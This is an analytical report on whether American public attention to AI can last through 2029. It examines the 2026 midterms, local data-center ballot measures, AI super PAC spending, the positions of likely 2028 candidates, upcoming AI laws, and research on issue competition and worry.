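Opinion on data centers is not yet firmly divided by party. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed building data centers in their communities. The law professor Nathaniel Persily told the *Newsweek* webinar that Mills covered that Democrats and Republicans differed little in places voting to restrict data centers.

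### How candidates used AI in 2026

Democrats advertised heavily on technology and AI. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found Democratic ads against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races. Technology and AI ranked sixth by spending among the subjects of Democratic ads, ahead of crime, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The party's House campaign committee posts suggested messages online for allied groups. In almost half of the key battleground races, these messages mentioned AI and data centers, often to attack Republicans for supporting tax breaks for developers.

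Catastrophic AI risk came up in at least one campaign, in Montana, where an ad featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Republicans attacked data centers too. Hashim and colleagues note that a Trump-backed super PAC criticized Democrats for their ties to the industry. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

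Several candidates who campaigned on data centers or AI won. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" (Engadget, *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*). Gina Hinojosa used unease about data centers in her successful campaign for governor of Texas. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel won a House seat after making his support for state AI laws central to his campaign (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Rutinel's win is more relevant to AI regulation than the other two because he campaigned on rules for the technology itself.

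It is much harder to show that AI as an issue decided these races, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. They took Senate seats in Kansas and Iowa as well as Ohio and Texas. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said "We won on affordability", and in Bangladesh Chronicle's *US midterm results* he listed living costs, the economic effects of the Iran war and corruption as priorities. Greg Abbott, a Republican, lost in Texas and Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, won in Pennsylvania, although Mills reported that both had become more skeptical of data centers before election day.

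The August survey offers some evidence of a link between opposing data centers and voting Democratic. Among opponents of data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But Trump strongly supports data centers, so some people may oppose them because they dislike him. CBS News found that most Republican voters opposed having a data center in their area and still voted mainly for Republicans.

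### Forty votes out of 41

On November 3, voters in ten states voted against data-center development in 40 of 41 local contests. Mills, citing the election-tracking website Ballotpedia, reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have made development easier. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for extra review of large industrial projects, including data centers.

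The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that this total gave an incomplete picture. Twenty-one of the successful measures were in Ohio, and they ranged from outright bans to zoning and approval rules. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reports that Wilmington held four separate votes on rezoning particular plots, and about 80% of voters opposed each one. If the other 17 communities held one vote each, that would account for all 21 measures, but four of them would reflect the opinion of a single town.

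Ohio doesn't account for the overall pattern, since opponents also won 19 of the 20 contests elsewhere. Cato's point about variety is stronger. Many measures apply only to facilities that use more than a set amount of power, often 25 megawatts, or last for a limited period such as 180 days, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). State law often protects projects that already have approval. The title of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) is misleading because the votes were local, many measures fell short of a ban, and opponents lost the only contest in North Dakota that day.

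Some of the votes were nevertheless severe. The New Republic describes a Kansas measure that puts a ten-year ban on facilities using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, unless voters reverse it. In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned data centers by two to one and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved one for Meta.

These towns were not a random sample, which is a bigger problem than Ohio's share. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), and people are more likely to collect signatures where they expect to win. Mother Jones put the combined vote against development at 77%, while 65% of adults in the August survey opposed local data centers. Much of that 12-point gap could come from where the votes took place. But if the national figure is close to 65%, most towns that hadn't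 voted would probably have opposed data centers too.

### Data centers as a local reminder of AI

Data centers can disturb neighbors with noise or raise electricity bills, even for people who never follow news about AI. In WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), reporter Isabel Nissley connected the results to affordability. People told her they were already making hard choices about money and feared having to cut more if their bills kept rising.

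Data centers and the disputes over them will outlast the 2026 campaign. Ohio had more than 200 data-center projects planned or under construction, and Nissley expected most of those with permits to go ahead. One campus in the state, where OpenAI has secured 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, is due to open in stages from 2028, according to UA.News' *US voters back data center restrictions in 40 votes*. Those 8 gigawatts are 320 times the 25-megawatt limit in many of the local measures. Campaigners also want a statewide vote in 2027 on adding that limit to Ohio's constitution, which would put data centers on the ballot in a year without a national election.

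Opponents could also lose interest because they have won. Once a town bans data centers, its residents have none to oppose and may stop thinking about AI. Companies might remove the main financial grievance by paying for their own power. Amy Acton, who won the Ohio governorship, supports a moratorium that would require companies to cover all utility costs and employ only union labor. If a deal like that held bills down, noise and water use would probably not keep the whole state interested.

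Much of the opposition has little to do with AI risk. When respondents in the August survey explained their objections in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. The first three types of complaint outnumbered distrust by about four to one, although one person may have given several reasons. Higher electricity bills are a cost of building AI, but the same computers would raise bills just as much if they were used for something else. Angela Huffman, who organized opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, told reporters she did not object to AI in general.

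The exit polls also suggest that local fights did not make people much more concerned about AI. According to the Cato Institute, 55% of voters in Ohio called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, compared with 57% in Texas, 53% in Mississippi and 56% nationally. If ballot fights and Brown's campaign had turned data centers into a wider worry about AI, Ohio's figure should have been noticeably higher than the others. The comparison is rough, because only 18 Ohio communities voted on measures and the question combined AI with data centers. Still, the result is consistent with the Annenberg survey, in which opposition to data centers rose sharply while expectations of AI stayed about the same.

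Some voters may nevertheless be using data centers to express a broader unease. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard voters say that the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control. They had few ways to vote on that feeling other than voting on a data center. This might help keep the subject in local politics, but it wouldn't show politicians which AI policies voters want.

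### Campaign money

Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, favors one national framework over separate state laws. It raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

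Its main rival, Public First, wants stricter rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to the nonprofit behind Public First on condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that at least $5.5 million of the money the nonprofit had passed to super PACs came from other donors, whom the nonprofit did not name.

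*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. About 42% of that, $21.3 million, went to one race, the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Alex Bores, a state lawmaker who had written an AI regulation bill, lost that primary to Micah Lasher. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). A losing candidate has reason to see it that way, but he did become much better known and later founded a group to influence Democrats' AI policy.

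Both networks spent far less in the general election. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in mid-to-late October. Critics whom Sledge interviewed thought the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. Another possible reason is that primaries have fewer voters, so the same money can have more influence there.

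It is hard to tell from the results whether the money worked. Most of the candidates Leading the Future backed were already favorites, and they won. Its riskier choices mostly lost, including Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina and the House candidates Laurie Buckhout and Aaron Flint, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. But all three were Republicans running in a very good year for Democrats. For the same reason, Flint's defeat is weak evidence of the influence of Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI that spent more than $1 million against him.

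The industry's ads were often about subjects other than AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised the Utah Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another that called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's affiliates supported both men. Ads like these can help elect members of Congress from either party who are friendly to the industry, without reminding viewers that AI is an issue.

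Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) compares this approach to that of the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily on elections to resist regulation. For AI companies, success could mean that politicians in both parties avoid the subject. The 2026 results made the threat of industry spending less credible, since many candidates attacked the industry and won.

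### The 2028 race

The day after the midterms, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, declared in *Special Edition* that AI would be the number-one issue of the next presidential election (Lehane, 2026). He had an obvious interest in presenting his company's technology as central to national life, and the 2026 polls do not support that much confidence. But more of the likely candidates now have a position on AI.

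In August 2026, most potential Democratic contenders were avoiding Senator Bernie Sanders's call to pause AI development, and some strategists worried that the party would be unprepared in 2028 (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*). Within a day of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September, at least 22 elected officials had responded to his post. By the end of October, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, described Democrats as turning anxiety about AI into a rallying cry.

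The positions below come from The Big Picture's *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026), Stokel-Walker's *Where the candidates stand on AI* (2026), The American Conservative's *Potential Vance Challengers Adopt AI Criticism Ahead Of ’28*, and Boston 25 News' *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*.

| Possible candidate | Party | Position on AI by late 2026 |
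|---|---|---|
| JD Vance | Republican | Fears that heavy regulation would help China and the biggest AI companies; said the companies' calls for oversight felt like a "Trojan horse" |
| Ted Cruz | Republican | Wants "substantially more regulation", having earlier supported a federal ban on state AI rules |
| Ron DeSantis | Republican | Signed limits on data centers in Florida and proposed a state AI bill of rights |
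| Gavin Newsom | Democrat | Signed AI safety laws in California and ordered work on a "kill switch" requirement |
| Pete Buttigieg | Democrat | Wants federal regulation like that for nuclear power or aviation |
| Jon Ossoff | Democrat | Called for inspectors in AI laboratories and an international treaty |
| Mark Kelly | Democrat | Wants AI companies to pay into a fund for workers who lose out |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Democrat | Co-sponsors a ban on superintelligence, but calls "tech oligarchs" the biggest threat to humanity |

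The Democrats in the table all want more regulation, so their primary may be decided by how far each would go. They could easily split over a pause, because a candidate who supports one can accuse the others of timidity. The Republicans disagree more fundamentally. Vance presents AI mainly as a source of national strength, while DeSantis has spent years attacking technology companies. If Cruz or DeSantis runs against Vance, Republican voters could hear criticism of AI from their own side, which might keep the issue from becoming more partisan.

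A general election between Vance and almost any of these Democrats would give voters a clear contrast on AI. If the Republican nominee were Cruz or DeSantis, both parties' candidates might promise regulation and spend the debates on subjects where they disagree more. In a survey Harbath presents in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, 81% of voters called it essential or important that 2028 candidates have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. That figure may overstate the pressure on candidates, because respondents give up nothing by asking for a plan and candidates can satisfy them with a page on a website.

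### What could make both parties drop AI

Divided government should keep AI in political debate until the 2028 election. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and some of them want to question AI executives under oath. Senator Ed Markey joked to Miller and colleagues about how many subpoenas the companies would receive. Trump can veto any strict law, which would give Democrats an issue to campaign on. A limited compromise on a popular subject, such as chatbots and children, could weaken that issue because both parties could claim they had acted.

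Democrats also have reasons to say less about AI. Some of their candidates have accepted the industry's support, and construction unions want the work that data centers bring. Mamo had watched voters turn against data centers but still thought a national ban was a bad idea because parts of the country needed the investment. If AI companies were also supporting growth and tax revenue, a Democratic president elected in 2028 would find it hard to keep attacking them. Republicans could then take up the issue if they were willing to criticize an industry they had defended under Trump.

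Electoral pressure will be weakest in 2029, when there are no regular elections for Congress or the presidency. New Jersey and Virginia elect governors that November. Northern Virginia has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, so Virginia's candidates will probably have to discuss them even if national politicians have stopped.

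## Can laws, agencies and advocacy groups keep attention up between events?

A state office that must report on AI companies every year will keep doing so through 2029, including in years without congressional elections. Downs thought agencies and programs created during a past alarm were one reason an issue keeps getting some attention after its peak. Such agencies give reporters something to cover when nothing has gone wrong, but they can also lead the public to think someone is taking care of the problem.

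### How an issue survives without a crisis

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk treated public attention as a scarce resource that problems compete for in "public arenas" such as newspapers, legislatures, courts and foundations. Each arena has a limited carrying capacity. For example, a newspaper has only so many pages, and a Senate committee can hold only so many hearings in a year. A problem that gains room therefore tends to displace another. People promoting a problem also need a steady supply of drama, because audiences tire of repetition.

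Action by one institution can prompt others to act, which can keep AI in the news without a new accident. Suppose a state regulator publishes a report on fourteen safety incidents at AI companies. A reporter who covers AI writes about it, and an advocacy group sends the article to its members. Some of them write to a state senator, who calls a hearing, and the reporter writes a second story about the hearing.

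This process has limits. Hudson's *Celebrity status* reproduces a summary of Geels and Penna's model, in which a few problems become celebrities and most stay on the margins. A larger group in between gets some attention because professionals, activists and interest groups work to keep it there. Institutions could probably hold AI in that middle group for years. AI might then score low but steadily on Gallup's open question, as climate change and health care do.

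Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, shows how scheduled reports can keep an issue in the news. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, use its creation in 1965 as an example of sudden change in a usually slow political system. Medicare's trustees must report on its finances each year, and newspapers regularly pick out the date when its hospital fund is expected to run short. That date is easy to understand and affects people who depend on the program, but most AI safety reports contain nothing comparable.

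Baumgartner and Jones also argue, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (2009), that institutions created in a burst of enthusiasm keep shaping policy after it fades. One of their main cases is nuclear power. Early excitement helped the Atomic Energy Commission and a powerful joint committee of Congress promote reactors for decades, including years when few people outside the industry followed the subject. Opponents eventually took the argument to courts, licensing hearings and state governments, and Congress abolished both bodies in the 1970s.

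The nuclear case is good evidence that institutions last, but it also suggests that they may not hold public attention. The commission had the most freedom when the public wasn't watching. An AI office whose staff deal mainly with AI companies could become just as comfortable working out of public view. It might also do less over time, since Peters and Hogwood found that government organizations were most active around the peak of public concern. Much depends on whether the law requires the office to publish what it learns.

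### The legal calendar to 2029

The table lists the main dates as they stood in late 2026. The last column is a judgment about who is likely to notice.

| Date | What happens | Likely audience |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect for developers of the most powerful models | Specialists, until the state penalizes a famous company |
| From January 2027 | California begins annual summaries of AI safety incidents and whistleblower reports | Specialists |
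| December 2, 2027 | EU duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education | Employers, and some of the Europeans they assess |
| 2028 | Illinois's audits of frontier developers begin | Specialists, unless a company fails |
| August 2, 2028 | EU duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Manufacturers |

New York's law is the most promising source of American news. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will issue annual reports. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those sums are small for a leading AI company, but a lawsuit naming the company would be easy for reporters to cover. California's summaries of incident reports will be harder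 for them to use, because the law requires officials to combine the reports and remove identifying details.

The EU's Digital Omnibus, which the National Law Review reported took effect in July 2026, postponed some high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 and others from August 2027 to August 2028. They could be delayed again. If the December 2027 date holds, many Europeans will get notices that an employer or bank is using AI to help make decisions about them. Few laws reach the public so directly, but people may learn to ignore these notices, as most did with the cookie banners that European privacy rules put on nearly every website.

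An Illinois audit would matter to the public mainly if the auditor refused to approve a well-known company's safeguards or someone leaked a bad report. Conflict over the state laws could attract more attention than compliance with them, because a fight between the federal government and New York would have opponents and a winner. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could still replace them with a national standard.

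Few events are scheduled for 2029. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, calls for a review by that August of how the law is working. The annual American reports should continue, but by then they will be routine. Unless regulators find something alarming, laws alone are unlikely to draw much public attention that year.

### Who raises the issue for a living

Campaigners can turn a dull official document into a news story, and there are many more of them than there were in 2023. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 500 people work full-time on non-technical AI safety, which includes policy and advocacy, up from about 100 in 2022. More thorough counting may explain some of the increase, but the true number has almost certainly grown a great deal.

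Philanthropic money has grown too. In November 2023, ten American foundations committed more than $200 million to AI projects in the public interest. In October 2025, a group including some of the same foundations announced Humanity AI, which plans to spend $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year. Much of that will go to subjects such as education and the arts rather than to campaigns about AI risk. The industry's political funding has grown faster. Leading the Future, its largest network of super PACs, did not exist in 2023 and raised more than $100 million in 2025.

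The new groups also reach people whom the older ones did not. The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret* describes Humans First, whose president, Amy Kremer, is a longtime Trump supporter. The group organized a letter to Trump signed by dozens of activists, most of them conservatives. Kremer complained that a ham sandwich from a New York street corner faces more regulation than AI. Listeners can understand that comparison without knowing how a language model works, so a talk-radio host could use it even on days without AI news.

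Specialist journalism is smaller but has a similar effect. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, began as Shakeel Hashim's newsletter and had several reporters by 2026. Its nonprofit publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, also helps place reporters in other newsrooms to cover AI. Reporters hired to cover AI have to find something to write about it every week, even when general reporters can move on to the next crisis. Much of their work will reach people who already follow the subject, but the wider public also benefits from having reporters who will have read a document when it contains something startling.

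This capacity could also shrink. David Meyer and Douglas Imig argue in *Political Opportunity and the Rise and Decline of Interest Group Sectors* that groups with a common agenda are best studied together, because the political environment affects them all. A hostile government can help such groups recruit. The Sierra Club's membership roughly doubled in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration was trying to loosen environmental rules. Trump's dismissal of AI risk may be helping AI groups in the same way. If so, a friendlier president in 2029 could reduce their donations. AI groups also depend heavily on a few foundations and wealthy donors, who can change their priorities faster than a hundred thousand members each paying $30 a year.

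### When official action calms people down

In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), the political scientist Murray Edelman asked why people who had demanded regulation of business so often went quiet once they got it. He preferred the word "quiescence" to "apathy" because an observer can see whether people are making demands but not what is in their minds.

In Edelman's account, the wider public is unorganized and mostly sees a law's symbols, such as the signing ceremony and the stern title. These reassure people that someone has the threat under control, and they stop pressing for action. The industry is organized, so it watches how the law affects its profits and keeps lobbying the regulator after the law has passed. It can then obtain weak enforcement with little opposition.

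*A Must Read* (2010), a post on the economics site Econlib, applied the idea to banking. It accused Elizabeth Warren, who was then setting up a federal bureau to protect borrowers, of supplying symbolic reassurance. Warren's later career is a reason to doubt that such reassurance always ends attention. She entered the Senate in 2013 and kept attacking the banks for years, with a far larger audience than she'd had as a law professor.

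Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check those controls, work with an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the arrangement. The auditors report to that committee. According to the text, it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

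Nothing in the accord was enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that the commitments "should give people more confidence" in the technology. But Zachary Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

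### Did the accord reassure anyone?

The polls taken before and after the signing can't settle this, although it is easy to read an answer into them. The Straits Times reported that in the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 39% of adults said AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% said it was having a positive one. The rest were unsure or did not answer. The Pulse of NH reported that in the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll published in October, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good.

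The two polls can show either an 18-point rise in hostility after the accord or a 21-point fall, depending on whether the September figure includes the undecided. Half of the September sample did not choose a side, while almost everyone in the second poll did. Among those with an opinion in September, 78% were negative. Both changes probably come from the wording of the questions. A fair test would repeat the Reuters/Ipsos question with another sample of all adults. With about 1,300 people each time, it could reliably detect a change of roughly 4 points or more.

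Less direct evidence suggests that the accord changed little. Voters' belief that AI could threaten humankind was about the same in October as in August 2025, and it is unlikely that the attack on Hugging Face raised it and the accord lowered it by the same amount. Five weeks after the signing, voters sided against data-center development almost everywhere they had the chance. That is weaker evidence, because voters had no reason to expect the accord to lower their electricity bills.

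There are also good reasons why this reassurance might not work. The National's *Trump, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk try to calm voter fears* (2026) reports that most Americans already distrusted both Trump and the companies on AI, and that Trump had spent weeks calling fears about it a hoax. That dismissal makes it hard for him to calm people about the danger.

The accord was also weaker than what people said they wanted. MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026), published three days after the signing, reported a poll in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported that a vast majority favored requiring companies to meet independent safety benchmarks. Many of the interviews for these polls probably took place before the signing, so the polls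 measure the demand the accord had to satisfy rather than the public's response to it.

Organized critics make it harder to reassure the public with symbolic measures, because they read the text, object to it and use the announcement to ask for more. In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, as Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported. The White House soon insisted that it was not overseeing all new models. In News Times' *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026), Riki Parikh, policy director of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that promotes safeguards, said the voluntary approach "isn't enough" and urged Congress to make participation mandatory.

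A real law could reassure voters more than the accord, as the 2022 gun law may have done. For AI, the most likely such law is a bipartisan act on chatbots and children, publicly backed by parents' groups. If the main advocacy groups called it a victory, voters would hear few complaints and might reasonably turn to other issues.

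## Can AI hold attention against war, the economy and immigration?

People can stop thinking about AI because something more urgent comes up, even if no law has reassured them. Between February and April 2026, the share of Americans who named war in the Middle East as the country's most important problem rose from under 0.5% to 8%, while the share who named immigration fell from 20% to 11%. Political scientists call this displacement issue competition. AI will face it through 2029 from wars and price rises whose timing nobody can predict.

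### Why the public agenda is small

In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992), the communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu described the competition for public attention as a zero-sum game, in which a new issue can gain attention only if others lose it. A network newscast at the time had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of *The New York Times* had room for about eight. Cable channels and newsletters were already adding to the supply of news, but Zhu doubted that they allowed people to follow more issues, because people had no more time or power of concentration than before. Even when researchers let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five.

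Zhu put the theory into an equation. With a single rival issue, it is:

ΔP = b × M × Q − c × N × P

P is the share of people who name the issue, and Q is the share who name its rival. M is the amount of news about the issue, N is the amount about the rival, and b and c measure how strongly each kind of news moves people. The first product is the share of people the issue gains from its rival, and the second is the share it loses to the rival. ΔP, the difference between them, is the change in the issue's share by the following week.

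To test the idea, Zhu followed three issues from June 1990 to April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession. He compared 16 national polls with counts of stories on the *Times*'s front page and the three networks' evening news. The deficit and the war took attention from each other. News about the deficit drew attention from the war around the government shutdown of October 1990. War news drew attention from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and again when American-led forces prepared to fight. But news about the war and the deficit made people more concerned about the recession. Zhu thought this was because reporters covering those stories often speculated about the damage to the economy.

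This is a weak test. With only 16 polls for 48 weeks, Zhu estimated at least two-thirds of the weekly opinion figures by drawing straight lines between polls. The three issues made up only about 40% of the public's answers, and national totals can't show whether the same people switched from one issue to another. But later research with much more data supports the main claim. *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022) analyzed Gallup's most-important-problem polls from 1958 to 2020 and found that issues mostly competed, with no change over time in the balance between competition and cooperation. Social media do not seem to have removed the limit on public attention. *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda* (Jang and Park) found that after the Sewol ferry sank in South Korea in 2014, topics displaced one another on Twitter and blogs as well as in online news.

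Zhu and Maxwell McCombs had also measured the American agenda in a 1995 study of the same Gallup question. They measured how many issues the agenda held at once, how evenly people's attention was spread across them, and how quickly issues came and went, according to a summary by Camargo, John and colleagues (2021) in *Measuring the Volatility of the Political Agenda in Public Opinion and News Media*. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, attention became more evenly spread and issues turned over faster. When Jill Edy and Patrick Meirick updated the work, they confirmed the wider spread but found that turnover had changed little. They also criticized the original study for measuring turnover with a method doctors use to estimate how long patients survive, because an issue that has disappeared can return. AI risk has done so several times since 2014.

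Camargo and colleagues propose a simpler measure of how crowded an agenda is, the "effective number of issues", which is the number of equally popular issues that would divide attention as much as the real, unequal ones do. The formula is 2^H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p and p is each issue's share of all answers. For the answers Gallup published for July 2026, it gives about 17 issues, or about 12 if all economic answers count as one. So the country's agenda is much more crowded than any one person's. A crowded agenda helps a minor issue survive, since only a small group of people has to put it first, but it also makes it harder for any issue to dominate, because the people who would have to switch to it are scattered among a dozen others.

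### Limited attention and limited worry

A war or recession could draw people's attention away from AI, and it might also make them less worried about it. A mother whose son has just been sent to a war zone may read nothing about AI for six months, yet tell a pollster that it worries her as much as before. What psychologists call the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis predicts instead that her worry about AI would fall. *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry and finite pool of attention hypotheses* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the idea that people have limited emotional resources for worry, so becoming more worried about one threat makes them less worried about others.

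The pandemic was an unusually good test because it gave almost everyone something new to worry about at the same time. Most of the research studied its effect on concern about climate change, which, like AI risk, is long-term and hard to see. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into lockdown (*Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, 2021). The average answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. People had become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

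People talked about climate much less once the pandemic began, though. In about 124 million tweets sent from the UK, the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the following six months. A big new topic dilutes every other topic's share, but dilution can't explain a fall that large. Only 1.5% of the tweets contained "covid". Even if ten times as many discussed the pandemic without using that word, dilution would have cut the climate share only to about 0.12%.

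Sisco and colleagues looked for the same split between attention and worry in data from the United States, Italy and China, and checked the results against a large American sample followed over time. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Some people may have seen the two threats as connected, which could have kept them worried about both, but Sisco and colleagues found that this didn't fully explain the result. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that there is little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

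Smirnov and Hsieh, in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, found less discussion of climate change on Twitter when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher. They presented this as support for the finite pool of worry, the idea that people worry less about one threat when they worry more about another. But the result fits a limit on attention just as well, because people can tweet less about something that still worries them. A follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025), came closer to measuring worry by counting emotional words. It found that tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anxiety during COVID-19 surges. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years, which suggests that a rival crisis displaces other concerns most while it is new.

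War seems an even harder test than a pandemic. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) used a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Among people who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56% were worried about suffering climate-related weather within three years, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, sex and region. War may not have caused the extra worry, since an anxious person might give high answers to both questions. But if people had a finite pool of worry, those most affected by the war would be expected to worry less about the climate than those least affected.

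The evidence on economic crises and support for policy is less reassuring. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite British and American research in which concern about climate change fell after the 2008 recession. According to Evensen and colleagues, people in the British research expressed this change as doubt that climate change was real or serious. Błaszczyk and Dyczek also describe a European experiment in which mentioning COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced support for climate policies, although a German experiment found no such effect from the war in Ukraine. Voters might therefore stay worried about AI through a recession but decide that regulating it can wait.

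So far, concern about AI seems to be holding up, as concern about climate change did during the pandemic but not after the 2008 financial crisis. Voters were about as likely to think AI could threaten humankind after the war with Iran began as before. Concern about climate change may have survived the pandemic partly because it was decades old. Evensen and colleagues suggest that it had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. Opinion about AI has had less time to settle, and YouGov's measure of fear about human extinction fell after 2023 even without a pandemic.

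### What rose and fell in 2026

Gallup's monthly answers show how fast issues can displace one another.

| Most important problem | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War in the Middle East | 1% | <0.5% | 5% | 8% | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| War in general | 3% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Fuel prices | <0.5% | <0.5% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Cost of living, inflation | 11% | 8% | 10% | 11% | 15% | 14% | 11% |
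| Immigration | 10% | 20% | 14% | 11% | 8% | 9% | 12% |
| Environment, climate change | <0.5% | 1% | <0.5% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Total of all answers | 140% | 135% | 133% | 134% | 133% | 137% | 133% |

By September, Gallup's figure for war in the Middle East was back up to 7%, and inflation had been as high as 16%.

The question lets people name several problems, so someone worried about the war can also name AI. In practice, most people name only one. In July, people who had an opinion gave about 1.3 answers each on average. The total also didn't grow when the war began. From February to April, the two war categories and fuel prices together gained about 15 points, while immigration, the courts and elections together lost 15. The near-perfect match is partly luck, and other categories moved too, but Americans evidently did not respond to the war by naming more problems.

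The war may not have caused all of the fall in mentions of immigration. Mentions had already swung widely over the winter, before the war, and February's figure could have been a brief peak. They recovered to 12% by July, when 24% of Republicans named immigration, compared with 5% of Democrats. Prices had the reverse pattern, at 5% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats. An issue that one party's supporters keep raising can lose a few points to a war and regain them, but neither party's supporters raise AI that consistently.

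The war also shows that a new issue can get onto the public agenda within weeks. In July, AI would have needed 6% to tie the fifth most common answers. War in the Middle East had passed 6% by April from a lower starting point. Its share then fell by more than half in three months, while Americans were still naming high prices, which the war may have made worse.

Climate change was the steadiest of these issues, staying between just below 0.5% and 1% regardless of other events. An issue that small is unlikely to fall much further, because the few people who name it are probably committed to it. If technology stays near 1% in Gallup's polls through another war or recession, that will be weak evidence that AI can hold public attention.

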